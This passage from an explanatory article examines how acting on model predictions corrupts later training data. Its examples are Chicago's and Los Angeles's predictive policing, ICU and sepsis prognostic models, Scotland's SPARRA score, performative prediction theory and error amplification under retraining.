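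Selective labels may have made the list look more accurate, too. The police know who fired a gun only if they solve the case. Suppose 10 people on a list and 10 people off it each commit one shooting, and officers who check the list first solve 6 of the shootings by listed people but only 3 of the others. The record then shows twice as many offenders on the list as off it, although the real numbers are equal. Saunders and colleagues cite a claim by the model's developers that 29% of the top 400 people in a newer version were involved in gun violence within 18 months. If "involved" includes arrests for shootings, some of this apparent accuracy could come from officers using the list.

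Chicago's records do not show how large either effect was. The department did not recalculate the scores between August 2016 and January 2019, so new arrests could not raise them then. Nobody evaluated versions 2 to 5, and the department ended the programme in November 2019. The case does document how officers read the outputs, and that the arrests they made could become inputs.

### The Los Angeles trial

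The main evidence against biased feedback comes from a field experiment. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) analysed arrests during a trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers received a map with 20 boxes, each 500 feet square, to patrol when they had time. A random draw decided whether the boxes came from an algorithm or from one of the division's crime analysts, and the officers did not know which.

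The ethnic make-up of the people arrested did not differ significantly between algorithm days and analyst days, either across the divisions or inside the boxes. Total arrests stayed about the same in two divisions and were slightly lower on algorithm days in the third. Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled when the algorithm chose the locations, but those boxes also had more crime. Arrests per crime were similar in two divisions, and in the third they fell from 14.9% to 8.5%. If officers had made arrests merely because a place was in an algorithm's box, this rate should have risen.

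The trial shows what officers did with the maps in the short run better than a simulation does, but the analysts' maps may also have been biased, and the trial would not have revealed a bias that both kinds of map shared. Brantingham and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the arrests were biased. They also counted only arrests, which make up about 1.6% of the department's contacts with the public. Officers might have stopped or searched more people in the boxes without arresting more, though the researchers consider this unlikely.

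The trial is much weaker evidence about long-run feedback. Each division used the algorithm's map on some days and the analysts' map on others, chosen at random, so crimes recorded on both kinds of day entered the same files. The algorithm learned from those files, and the analysts could consult them too. If the algorithm's patrols had gradually distorted the record, the distortion could have affected both kinds of map and largely disappeared from the comparison. An experiment would have to keep whole divisions on one kind of map for years to detect it, but the longest of the three tests lasted 239 days.

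The choice of crimes also made a runaway loop unlikely. The algorithm predicted burglary, car theft and theft from cars, using data on crimes that were mostly reported by the public. In the urn model, patrols do not influence such reports. The Los Angeles result is therefore compatible with the Oakland simulation, in which Lum and Isaac studied drug crime and assumed that patrols would find more of it. Brantingham and colleagues see some reason for optimism where a department uses the same methods and data, but say that pessimism may be justified if the data include arrests or crimes that police pursue at their own discretion.

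### Predictive policing in 2026

Predictive systems remain in use, and some now select people for officers to stop. In *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions*, Laperruque (2026) describes a US Border Patrol programme that searches licence plate records for "suspicious" driving patterns and flags vehicles for officers to pull over. Techdirt's *predictive policing* page quotes a September 2026 investigation by 404 Media, which found that Border Patrol units also analyse Americans' financial activity. The units pass tips to local police, who stop drivers they do not suspect of any specific crime.

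Such stops would produce selective labels. An officer who searches a flagged car learns whether it contains anything illegal, but nobody learns what was in the similar cars that drove past. It is not publicly known whether the software is trained on the results of these searches. If it is, a search that finds something will reinforce the pattern that got the car flagged, while people who carry the same things but drive differently will be missing from the data.

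Rules vary by country. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned assessing a person's risk of committing a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. The ban does not cover maps of places or systems that support a human assessment already based on objective facts linked to a crime. In the United States, *AI In Policing Surges While Rules And Oversight Lag Behind* (Watford, 2026) reports that police use of AI is growing faster than the rules on it. *Ontario urged to regulate AI use in criminal justice sector* (Law360 Canada) reports that a law reform institute has recommended a broad framework for AI in the province's criminal justice system.

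In June 2026, Amnesty International called for a ban on AI risk profiling (Computer Weekly, *Amnesty calls for ban on AI risk-profiling systems*, 2026). In Britain, where police use software to predict both places and people, Liberty is petitioning for binding rules on input data, training for officers and a named person accountable for every AI-assisted decision (*Demand Limits on Police AI*). Rules on input data could weaken the loop directly, for example by keeping patrol discoveries out of the training data. Officer training might have helped the Chicago commanders who misunderstood their scores. A named officer can answer for a particular stop but cannot see the crimes that went unrecorded because the patrol was elsewhere.

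## When acting on a prediction changes the outcome

Hospitals have fewer gaps in their records than police departments, because they usually find out whether a patient died. But a doctor who acts on a prediction can change the outcome before anyone records it. The label is then accurate, but it describes what happened under the treatment the prediction led to.

A self-fulfilling prediction comes true because people act on it. A self-defeating prediction is a correct warning that looks wrong afterwards because people acted on it and prevented the outcome. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives a medical example of each. A prediction that a patient will die may lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient then dies. A prediction that a patient will soon be back in hospital may prompt care that prevents the return. Challen, Denny and colleagues had already warned in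 *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (2019) that a model might predict a poor outlook for certain cancer patients and doctors might then choose palliative over curative care, and that the resulting deaths would reinforce what the model had learned.

### Life support for transplant patients

In *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) describe a hypothetical case involving venovenous ECMO, a form of life support in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. It is expensive and can cause serious complications, so doctors don't offer it to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. A model trained on records from 2015 to 2020 predicts a 9% chance of survival for a stem-cell transplant recipient with severe lung failure. Doctors therefore refuse ECMO to such patients between 2020 and 2025,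 and the patients die. When the hospital recalibrates the model on the new records, the predicted chance of survival falls to 0%.

What the 9% means depends on how many of the earlier patients received life support, which the example doesn't specify. Suppose 50 of 100 earlier patients received it and 9 of those 50 survived, while the other 50 all died. The 9% is correct for the whole group as doctors used to treat it, but the chance of survival with life support was 18%, well above the cut-off. A doctor who misreads the 9% as the chance of surviving on life support refuses treatment to patients who meet the hospital's own standard.

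After the policy change, a prediction of 0% is also accurate. An auditor who checked every label would find no mistakes, since the patients did die. If the machines improved enough to save 30% of such patients, the hospital's records wouldn't show it. A few overrides would not help much either. If doctors gave life support to 10 of the next 100 patients and 2 survived, a model that didn't take treatment into account would learn a survival rate of 2% and keep recommending refusal.

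### Septic shock and the warning that worked

In Balcarcel and colleagues' opposite example, a model predicts whether blood pressure will fall too low within six hours in general-ward patients with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. When the predicted risk is high, staff immediately give fluids and hydrocortisone, a steroid, and the blood pressure may never fall.

Suppose the model correctly gives each of 100 patients an 80% risk of an episode, and treatment prevents half of the 80 expected episodes. Staff see 40 episodes and 60 alarms that no episode followed. Only 20 of those 60 were false alarms. Treatment prevented an episode in the other 40, but nobody can tell which patients those were. A reviewer who compares predictions with outcomes will conclude that the model predicts twice the true risk. As Balcarcel and colleagues point out, the models that prompt the most successful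 treatment may look the least accurate, and staff may stop trusting them.

One suggestion is to record how often staff follow the model's recommendations. If they usually do and the model seems to be getting less accurate, it may still be working as intended, because acting on its predictions changes the outcomes. This is only a hint, because a model that had become inaccurate for some other reason could produce the same pattern.

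### A harmful model with a better score

In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) prove that harmful models can perform well on a standard test of discrimination, which in statistics means a model's ability to separate patients who will have an outcome from those who won't. The usual measure is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

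In their example, a medical centre decides to reserve radiotherapy, which has side effects, for patients with end-stage cancer who have a good chance of living another six months. It predicts this from how fast the tumour grew. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so the centre withholds radiotherapy from them, even though it would have helped them because fast-growing tumours respond better to it.

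The paper's main text gives no patient numbers for this example, so suppose there are 100 patients with each kind of tumour. Suppose also that radiotherapy makes no difference to survival for patients with slow-growing tumours but doubles it for those with fast-growing ones.

| | Six-month survivors, slow tumours | Six-month survivors, fast tumours | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model: everyone treated | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.60 |
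| After: only slow tumours treated | 60 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.71 |

Twenty more patients die within six months, and the AUC rises because the two groups' outcomes now differ more. If doctors overrode the model and treated half of the patients with fast tumours, there would be 10 extra deaths instead of 20, but the AUC would still rise, to 0.65.

A helpful model can instead lower its own AUC. Suppose that without treatment, 60 of 100 high-risk patients and 20 of 100 low-risk patients would have a heart attack. If doctors treat the high-risk group and halve its heart attacks to 30, the AUC falls from 0.71 to 0.57. A hospital that judged both models by their AUC would withdraw this one and keep the harmful one.

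The proof covers a deliberately simple case in which the model uses one yes-or-no feature, such as fast or slow growth. Before deployment, doctors treated either everyone or no one. Afterwards, the model's threshold alone determines who gets treatment, only one of the two groups gets it, and the mix of patients stays the same. Because only one group's treatment changes, the direction of the change in AUC shows whether patients gained or lost, given the old policy and whether the outcome is desirable. If the treatment helps both groups but only patients with a good outlook receive it under the model, the AUC cannot fall, regardless of the model's accuracy on historical data.

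Few hospitals have treated everyone or no one, but van Amsterdam and colleagues leave mixed policies and richer features to later work. Their numerical experiments suggest that the problem can arise without extreme conditions, since some harmful policies raised the AUC by more than 0.1 with treatment effects of ordinary size.

They also showed that a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment cannot have changed outcomes in their setting, because either treatment stayed the same or the change made no difference to the patients affected. In the radiotherapy example, a calibration check would show that the model predicts 40% survival for patients with fast tumours when only 20% survive. But the usual remedy is to recalibrate the model, which would lower the prediction to 20% and leave the harmful policy in place.

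Poor results after deployment are therefore ambiguous, and van Amsterdam and colleagues apply this point to the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals had deployed. In an outside test reported in *From Algorithm to Bedside*, the model had an AUC of 0.63 and missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis. Successful treatment could explain some of this in principle, but probably not most of it. If the model had identified 80 of every 100 patients heading for sepsis, treatment would have had to prevent 70 of those 80 cases to produce the same miss rate, with 10 cases caught and 20 missed.

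### Why a new score underestimates danger

Once doctors act on a score, its replacement learns from patients whom the old score helped to treat. Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2021), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, call it naive updating when developers fit a new model to such data and simply put it in the old one's place. If X is what the record contains about a patient and Y = 1 is a bad outcome, the two scores estimate different things:

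ρ₀ estimates P(Y = 1 | X)

ρ₁ estimates P(Y = 1 | X, doctors have received ρ₀)

The old score ρ₀ describes patients whose doctors had no score. The new score ρ₁ describes patients whose doctors had the old one, a situation that ends when the hospital replaces the old score with the new one.

Liley and colleagues give the example of a drug that makes emergency admissions more likely. Doctors learn of the danger from the old score and take patients off the drug, so fewer need emergency care. Developers then train a new score on the prescriptions recorded before the doctors intervened and the outcomes recorded afterwards. In these data, patients listed as taking the drug did fairly well, so the new score underestimates its danger. Similarly, a successful flu vaccination campaign could make flu look so harmless that vaccination seems unnecessary.

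Repeated naive updating can make the scores swing up and down. Suppose a patient's risk of emergency admission is 80% without help, and doctors do more for patients with higher scores, lowering the actual risk by half a point for each point of the score. The first score is 80%, and the resulting help lowers the risk to 40%. The second score is then 40%, which leads to less help, so the risk rises to 60%. Later scores are 50% and 55%, and they settle near 53%. If each point of the score lowered the risk by a full point, the scores would alternate between 80% and 0% forever. Liley and colleagues prove more generally that if an extra point on the score lowers the actual risk by at least one point near the value where the two match, the scores don't settle unless they start exactly at that value.

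A score that settles can still mislead the person reading it. The 53% correctly forecasts what happens when doctors see 53% and respond as usual. A doctor who reads it as the risk of doing nothing will underestimate that risk by 27 percentage points, and nothing on the screen shows that the number's meaning has changed. A settled score also doesn't generally direct limited help to where it would prevent the most harm.

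These results assume that each version of the model perfectly fits the latest data and ignores older data, that the patients are new each time, and that doctors always respond to a given score in the same way. Doctors who remembered that a kind of patient used to score 80% might keep helping such patients when the score fell to 40%, which would dampen the swings. Naive updating is harmless if nobody acts on the score, for example when a surgeon uses it only to tell patients what to expect.

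### A simulation with 130,000 admissions

To estimate how much accuracy a hospital's models might lose, Vaid, Sawant and colleagues simulated the use of models on records of about 130,000 intensive care admissions in New York and Boston. They first reported the work in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (2022) and published the final version as *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models* (2023).

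A label inversion is a change in the recorded outcome due to a deployed model's influence, such as when staff respond to a warning and save a patient who would otherwise have died. The effective intervention rate is the share of correct warnings that staff follow and that result in an inversion. If a model correctly warns of 100 deaths and the rate is 0.05, staff prevent 5 of them. The rate is low if staff ignore correct warnings or if they follow them but have no effective treatment.

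The researchers set each model's threshold so that it flagged 90% of patients with the outcome, then measured specificity, the share of patients without the outcome that it did not flag. They reported losses in specificity relative to a model whose predictions had not influenced anyone.

| Simulated situation | Published loss |
|---|---|
| A mortality model retrained once after use | 9% to 39% of specificity |
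| A new mortality model built after a kidney injury model had been in use | 8% to 15% of specificity |
| Mortality and kidney injury models used at the same time | 1% to 28% of effective accuracy |

One model can thus spoil another model's training data. In the preprint, 404 of the 1,074 deaths in one training set followed soon after acute kidney injury. When acting on a kidney model's predictions prevented some of those injuries, it also prevented deaths, and the records then contained patients who had arrived with alarming test results and survived. At an effective intervention rate of 0.5, 185 deaths became survivals. Using both models at once caused a different problem, because acting on one model's prediction changed the patient's condition and left the other model's prediction out of date.

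The size of the largest loss in specificity is somewhat uncertain. In the preprint, specificity fell from 0.44 to 0.27 after the first retraining at the lowest rate tested, 0.05, so the share of survivors wrongly flagged rose from 56% to 73%. But the average loss over all retrainings was 20% at that rate and only 31% at a rate ten times as high, so results from a single period evidently varied a lot.

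The simulation by Vaid and colleagues also assumed that 1% of the patients whom the model correctly classified as safe would come to harm because staff paid them less attention. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would die, and the model catches 90 of those deaths and correctly classifies 400 survivors as safe. At a rate of 0.05, acting on the warnings prevents 4 or 5 deaths, while neglect causes 4. Those 4 patients had looked safe, so a model that must catch 90% of deaths may have to flag many more people like them. Some of the lost specificity may therefore come from neglect of patients predicted to be safe rather than from successful warnings.

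Vaid and colleagues tested two fixes that use a record of which predictions staff had acted on. One gave the model an extra feature marking those patients, and the other removed them from the training data. After retraining, the fixes mostly restored the area under the precision-recall curve, but not specificity. Models relied too heavily on the extra feature and did worse on new patients. Removing patients made deaths even rarer in the data, which would hurt performance because the removed patients are the ones the model had correctly identified as at risk. For new models built after an earlier one, the fixes helped to varying degrees when the effective intervention rate was low and made no noticeable difference when it was high.

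The published paper concludes that no updating method seems to work in every situation, and that hospitals may have to record when staff use a model. In the University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?*, Girish Nadkarni, one of the senior researchers, says the findings are a reason to maintain predictive models carefully, not to consider them unreliable.

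Models can also perform worse if they are never retrained. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* replayed emergency department data from 2018 to 2023. A model left unchanged had an average AUC of 0.875, compared with 0.893 for one retrained every six months. The simulation included drift but not staff responses to the predictions, so it shows the benefit of fresh data without the damage that Vaid and colleagues measured.

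### Evidence from real health services

More recent simulations confirm that a model's success can look like failure. In *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated doctors treating more patients because of a model's predictions, while the model's true performance stayed constant. When the probability of treatment rose by 16 percentage points, the model's apparent sensitivity was off by about 40%, and the apparent share of its alarms that were correct was off by about 65%. A statistical correction could recover the true figures, but only with a good estimate of how well the treatment works.

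There is less evidence of this from hospitals. *Prospective validation and real-time implementation* describes a model that used live patient records to predict death after surgery. Its AUC was somewhat lower than in the original study, and doctors documented some interventions based on its predictions. But the model was used in only some cases, and the patients differed from those in the original data, so it is unclear whether the interventions contributed to the lower AUC.

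The closest real example of Liley's problem is the SPARRA score, which Scotland's health service has used since 2006 to predict who will need emergency admission within a year. Version 3, deployed in 2012–13, covers almost the whole population, and family doctors can look up their patients' scores. Liley, Bohner and colleagues trained version 4 on records from 2013 to 2018, when doctors could already see version 3 scores (*Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*, 2024). If doctors had helped patients with high scores to stay out of hospital, version 4 would underestimate the risk of similar patients.

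Nobody has measured how large this effect is. Version 3 was available everywhere, so there was no comparable group of patients whose doctors had no score. This also makes it hard to compare the two versions. Of the 50,000 people each version ranked highest, about 4,000 more of version 4's were later admitted. Version 4 uses better methods, but some of its lead could come from doctors acting on version 3's warnings and preventing admissions, which made those warnings look wrong.

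Liley, Bohner and colleagues propose showing doctors the higher of the two scores. If version 3 gives a patient 40% and version 4 gives 25%, the doctor sees 40%. This protects patients whose risk version 4 underestimates because of earlier help, but it slightly worsens discrimination and calibration. It also keeps any overestimates that version 3 makes. The health service plans to run version 4 without retraining, as it did with version 3 for a decade. In a test that supports this plan, a model trained on data up to May 2014 predicted admissions about equally well through 2017. But doctors never saw that model's scores, so the test is better evidence about ordinary drift than about feedback.

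### Lost accuracy and unfair treatment

Most of the losses in these studies are not bias in Friedman and Nissenbaum's sense. A retrained sepsis model that underestimates everyone's risk to the same degree may harm patients, but it doesn't favour some of them over others. Vaid and colleagues' main results are averages over all patients, so they show that accuracy fell but not how the loss was distributed among patients.

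The life-support example comes closer to unfair bias, because the harm falls on one kind of patient. Refusing a scarce treatment to people who are very unlikely to benefit can be reasonable, but a refusal is much harder to defend when it is based on a 0% survival rate that exists only because doctors refused everyone before. Balcarcel and colleagues note that life support may be futile for some patients at high risk of death, such as those with end-stage heart failure who cannot have a transplant, while others at equally high risk might benefit.

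Past disadvantage can start the same process. Van Amsterdam and colleagues observe that if a group has historically received poor care, an accurate model will predict worse outcomes for its members than for similar patients outside the group. If doctors then withhold an effective treatment because it seems futile, the additional deaths add emergent bias to the inherited bias of the original gap.

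Operators can also create a gap between groups that start out equal. Suppose groups A and B each have 100 patients, and every patient has a 40% chance of survival with a treatment and 20% without it. The model advises against treating any of them, and doctors accept this advice for 25 patients in group A and 75 in group B. Survival is then 35% in group A and 25% in group B. A retrained model that can infer group membership from other features will predict lower survival for group B, although the groups differed only in how often doctors withheld treatment. The labels correctly record who survived, so checking them against independent evidence cannot remove this bias, as it could with the fraud investigators' wrong verdicts.

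When predictions are self-defeating, retraining the model can harm the group that received better care. Suppose patients in both groups have an 80% risk of septic shock without treatment, treatment halves that risk, and staff act on 90% of the alarms for group A but only 30% of those for group B. The recorded rates of shock are then 44% for group A and 68% for group B. Group B is harmed from the start because staff ignore most of its alarms. If the retrained model raises an alarm only when the predicted risk is above 50%, group A is harmed later, since it no longer gets any warnings as a result of staff acting on the earlier ones.

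The Scottish case shows why the direction of the bias is hard to guess. Liley, Bohner and colleagues found that 20-year-olds in the most deprived areas had emergency admission rates similar to those of 70-year-olds in the least deprived ones, and they cite research showing that people in deprived areas miss more appointments with family doctors. If preventive help reached well-off patients more often, version 4 would underestimate well-off patients' risk more, and poorer patients would have more accurate scores because they had received less help.

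## What repeated retraining does to the bias

Most of the examples so far stop after one or two retrainings. Over many rounds, the size of a bias depends on how much of it each new model inherits and how much operators add. A simple rule combines the two:

next gap = k × current gap + u

The gap is an unjustified difference between two groups, such as a difference in false positive rates, measured in percentage points. Operators add a tilt of u in each round, and k is the share of the existing gap that carries over to the next version. The table starts with no gap and sets u at 2 points.

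| k | Gap after 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 20 rounds | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 3.9 | 4.0 | Settles at 4 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 8.2 | 17.6 | Settles at 20 |
| 1 | 2 | 10 | 40 | Keeps growing |
| 1.05 | 2 | 11.1 | 66.1 | Grows faster and faster |

When k is between 0 and 1, the gap settles at u / (1 − k), where retraining removes as much as operators add. When k is 1 or more, the gap grows without limit under this rule, although a real gap between two rates can't exceed 100 points. After two rounds the four gaps are 3, 3.8, 4 and 4.1 points, so an auditor could hardly tell a gap that will soon settle from one that will keep growing.

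The value of k also determines how long the bias lasts. Suppose the operators become perfectly even-handed, so that u falls to zero. A gap of 20 points then halves in one round if k is 0.5, takes about seven rounds to halve if k is 0.9, and never shrinks if k is 1.

Some of the earlier loops follow this rule. The urn of patrol records has a k of 1 when both areas have the same crime rate, because an early imbalance persists on average. The patient scores that settled near 53% had a u of 80 and a k of −0.5. That k was negative because doctors worked against the score, and a negative k makes results swing above and below their final value. The two-group label example, which had a 9-point difference in recorded rates after one round, shows only u.

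### When retraining settles

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, developed a general theory of such loops. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. Developers usually respond to the resulting changes in the data by retraining, which the theory describes as repeated risk minimisation:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(Z; θ) over cases Z drawn from D(θₜ)

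Here θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Z is a case with its features and label, and the loss ℓ measures how badly the model predicts that case. D(θₜ) is the distribution of cases that arises while version t is in use. Developers collect data under the current version, then fit the next version as if that distribution would stay the same.

A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces returns the same model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated risk minimisation converges to a single stable model if

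ε < γ / β.

- ε is the sensitivity of the data to the model. If the parameters change by one unit, the distribution of cases moves by at most ε. The measure of movement is the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other.
- γ measures how strongly the loss curves upwards around its lowest point. A large γ holds the best parameters in place when the data shift a little.
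- β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change when the data or the parameters change.

Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ, which is therefore an upper limit on k. If ε is 0.3, β is 2 and γ is 1, the limit is 0.6, and a model 10 units from the stable one is at most 6 units away after one retraining and 3.6 after two.

The guarantee no longer holds if any part of the condition fails, as the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) also stresses. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 1 whenever the prediction is below one half and 0 otherwise, so retraining alternates between predicting 1 and predicting 0 forever. Most neural networks have a loss that doesn't curve upwards everywhere, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that retraining them will settle.

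### Stable models can be wrong or unfair

Another of Perdomo and colleagues' examples follows the gap rule exactly. A feature X is either +1 or −1, which can stand for membership of two groups. The model predicts an outcome with probability ½ + θX, and the true probability is ½ + μX + εθX, so the prediction pulls the outcome towards itself. Retraining gives

θₜ₊₁ = εθₜ + μ,

which is the gap rule with k = ε and u = μ. The stable value is μ / (1 − ε).

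Suppose μ is 0.05 and ε is 0.4. If the model treated everyone alike, the outcome would occur in 55% of one group and 45% of the other. The loop settles at 58.3% and 41.7%, which widens the gap from 10 points to nearly 17. The stable model predicts these rates perfectly, so a calibration check would show no error.

Choosing the model with the lowest error on the data it produces would widen the gap between the groups here to 30 points. That model has a θ of μ / (1 − 2ε), or 0.25, and under its influence the outcome occurs in 65% of one group and 35% of the other. Its errors are smaller on average because outcomes far from an even chance are easier to predict.

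A stable model can also be very inaccurate. Perdomo and colleagues show that it is close to the most accurate model when feedback is weak and the loss is well behaved. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs problems in which the only stable model has the highest possible error. In these problems ε is between γ/(2β) and γ/β, so retraining still converges to that model.

*Addressing Polarization and Unfairness in Performative Prediction* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of unfairness in which applicants qualify if their true score is at least 0.5. People in the larger group, 70% of the population, can inflate their scores far more than people in the smaller group. Retraining raises the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.625 to offset the inflation, and the cut-off then stays there. The model classifies everyone in the larger group correctly, but only 88% of the smaller group. Its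 only errors are rejections of qualified people, nearly a quarter of those in the smaller group.

Jin and colleagues show that common methods of correcting for fairness at every retraining, such as adding a penalty for the difference in loss between groups, can prevent the loop from settling. *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed* (2022) reports that a risk assessment model can satisfy a fairness criterion on its training data but violate it once people use its predictions, because their decisions change the outcomes and hence the error rates.

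Stability also depends on what the label measures. On the recommendation platform whose errors settled at about 0.2, each decision raised or lowered the chance of a positive outcome by 20%. According to Baumann, the retrained model learned to predict these altered outcomes, so its estimates of users' underlying interests were wrong. Retraining didn't correct this error because it didn't show up in the labels.

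### False alarms that enter the record

Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated the loop with clinicians in it. They used 31,269 records from a Boston hospital's intensive care patients between 1996 and 2019, about 10% of whom died. The model predicts death, and the simulation repeats these steps:

1. The researchers set the model's threshold to a chosen false positive rate, usually 20%.
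2. A new batch of patients arrives. Whenever the model flags a patient who really survived, the clinician accepts the prediction with a probability called trust.
3. If the clinician accepts it, the simulation changes the patient's label from "survived" to "died". All other labels stay correct.
4. The researchers update the model on the altered batch and reset the threshold so that the false positive rate again appears to be 20%.

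In the simulation, only false alarms change labels. The reasoning is that a wrong prediction of death can be self-fulfilling, whereas a dying patient wrongly expected to live is treated and dies anyway. The simulation therefore leaves out labels that flip after a correct warning.

In one test the researchers shuffled the records so that the mix of patients did not change over time, and used logistic regression, a simple model that weighs each feature and adds up the results. Under full trust, the AUC stayed stable over 50 updates while the false positive rate kept rising. AUC measures only how well the model ranks patients, and that ranking hardly changed, but the model began to raise alarms for patients lower in the ranking.

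A simplified calculation shows why resetting the threshold doesn't help. Suppose each batch contains 900 true survivors, the model's ranking never changes, and developers use only the latest batch. The model flags 180 of the survivors, and because clinicians trust it completely, all 180 are recorded as deaths. The new threshold must flag 20% of the other 720, or 144. The model now flags 324 of the 900 true survivors, or 36%, although the rate in the hospital's records is still 20%. After the next batch, it flags 49% of true survivors.

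For other levels of trust, the same calculation gives

next false positive rate = 0.8 × trust × current rate + 20%.

This has the form of the gap rule, with k equal to 0.8 times the trust. Under full trust the actual false positive rate approaches 100%, but at 50% trust it settles at 33%. If clinicians accept 30% of false alarms about group A and 80% of those about group B, and the hospital sets a separate threshold for each group, the actual rates settle at 26% for group A and 56% for group B. An audit of the hospital's own records would show 20% for both.

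The trust results in Adam and colleagues' simulation are consistent with this calculation, although the simulation did not compare groups of patients. With constant trust of between 50% and 90%, false positives generally rose less than under blind trust. Varying the clinicians' own false-alarm rate from 1% to 20% made little difference to the curves.

The researchers also tried conditional trust, in which clinicians rely on the model less as it gets worse. Trust in each round was 1 minus the model's previous false positive rate, so a rate of 40% meant trust of 60%. They measured that rate on the original training data, whose labels were still clean. Conditional trust slowed the damage for XGBoost but not for a random forest (both methods combine many decision trees). The random forest's threshold rose quickly as developers tried to keep its apparent false positive rate at 20%. The higher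 threshold produced fewer false alarms on the original patients, so trust increased even as the model got worse on new ones. Conditional trust can only protect a model if it is based on the model's current errors.

The damage sometimes shows up in AUC too. When the researchers replayed the records in chronological order with a random forest, the AUC of the model caught in the loop fell below that of a model trained on data from 1996 and 1997 and never updated. A model updated on clean labels did better than both. Updating is therefore the best policy when the labels are clean but worse than doing nothing when they aren't, which leaves developers with a dilemma if they can't tell whether their labels are clean.

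Refitting on the most recent year alone was among the worst ways to update. Earlier research on records from the same hospital had recommended this method because it adapts quickly when a hospital changes its record system. Refitting on all the data limited the damage because the original labels diluted the corrupted ones.

### Throwing away suspect labels

Adam and colleagues tested three ways of removing suspect cases before each update and compared them with an oracle, a hypothetical method with perfect information about which labels are wrong. The most sophisticated of the three removed the flagged cases where the model's confidence was lowest, assuming these were the most likely to be false alarms. A cruder method estimated how many extra deaths the record contained and removed that many recorded deaths at random. The crudest discarded every case the model had flagged.

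The crudest method, removing every flagged patient, did best and came close to the oracle. Random removal was nearly as good, and removing low-confidence cases did worse than either. Removing every flagged patient may lose little because false alarms outnumber real deaths among them. At a false positive rate of 20%, a batch with 900 survivors and 100 deaths has 180 false alarms and at most 100 correct ones. But the ranking was the same at a rate of 5%, with only 45 false alarms, so this can't be the whole explanation. The researchers concluded that the assumptions behind the confidence method, such as well-calibrated predictions and no drift, did not hold.

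The result is weaker than it looks, because discarding flagged cases improved the AUC on these data even without a feedback loop. Discarding them also removes from the new data every death the model predicted, so the model learns nothing new about the kind of patient it already predicts will die.

Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022) tested more methods in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*. Discarding every flagged case again worked best on the intensive care data. The second-best method gave less weight to training examples that pulled the model away from a clean validation set, but it slowed learning when there was no feedback loop. Discouraging very confident predictions, which takes less compute, also helped, though less on a dataset about incomes. Removing low-confidence cases helped somewhat this time.

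Methods that try to identify individual wrong labels did poorly. On the income data, they found randomly scattered errors better than chance but were worse at finding errors the model had caused. On a credit risk dataset, none found the model's own errors better than chance. Random errors stand out because they differ from the labels of similar cases, whereas an error the model caused matches the model's predictions and often the labels of similar cases it also got wrong.

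### Thresholds, capacity and the spread of errors

The 2022 paper coined the term "error amplification" for the growth in a model's errors when it is retrained on labels that its earlier errors corrupted. Almost all its experiments assume the worst case, in which every false positive becomes a positive label. That is an adoption rate of 100% for false alarms. In most of the experiments on reliance, operators accepted a far smaller share of wrong outputs. So the results are better evidence about which designs are fragile than about how fast a real model would deteriorate.

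Thresholds matter because each false alarm can corrupt a label. Developers often pick the threshold with the highest F1 score, which gave a false positive rate of 19% on the intensive care data and 36% on the credit data. On the intensive care data, a stricter threshold with a 9% false positive rate had a slightly lower F1 score at first but gave better models on average after 2002. Adam and colleagues therefore recommend simulating several updates before deployment and choosing the threshold with the best average performance across them.

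A model's capacity, or how complicated a pattern it can fit, also matters. The researchers compared logistic regression with neural networks of up to four hidden layers. When the initial false positive rate was 10%, capacity made no clear difference. At 20%, the deepest network deteriorated much faster than logistic regression, although the network was the better model when labels were clean and data plentiful. A flexible network can fit thousands of wrong labels almost perfectly, while a simpler model cannot fit them all. Standard techniques that stop a network from fitting every detail substantially reduced the damage.

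Whether frequent updates did more damage depended on how much old data developers kept. When they kept all of it, many small updates did about as much damage as a few large ones. When they kept only a moving window of recent data, frequent updates were clearly worse, because the window soon contained no data from before deployment.

One experiment relaxed the worst-case assumption by varying p, the chance that a false alarm becomes a label. A model with a false positive rate of 20% and a p of 0.5 corrupts about as many labels in the first update as a model with a rate of 10% and a p of 1. But the first model deteriorated less. With a p of 0.5, half the errors disappear at random, so the corrected labels are spread over all kinds of wrongly flagged patients. Lowering the false positive rate with a stricter threshold removes only the errors near the cut-off, and every survivor with a very high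 score is still recorded as a death.

This is encouraging for human review, since operators who correct errors at random do more good than expected from the number of corrections they make. But operators with selective adherence don't correct at random. If they clear false alarms about one group and accept them about another, the second group's labels are almost uniformly wrong, and the next model is trained on few examples that contradict those errors.

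### Labels that no one reviews

In the extreme case, outputs become labels without any review. In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2022) studied models that learn from the internet while their own outputs accumulate there. For example, some users of a photo site let a model tag their pictures, and developers later train its successor on those pictures and tags.

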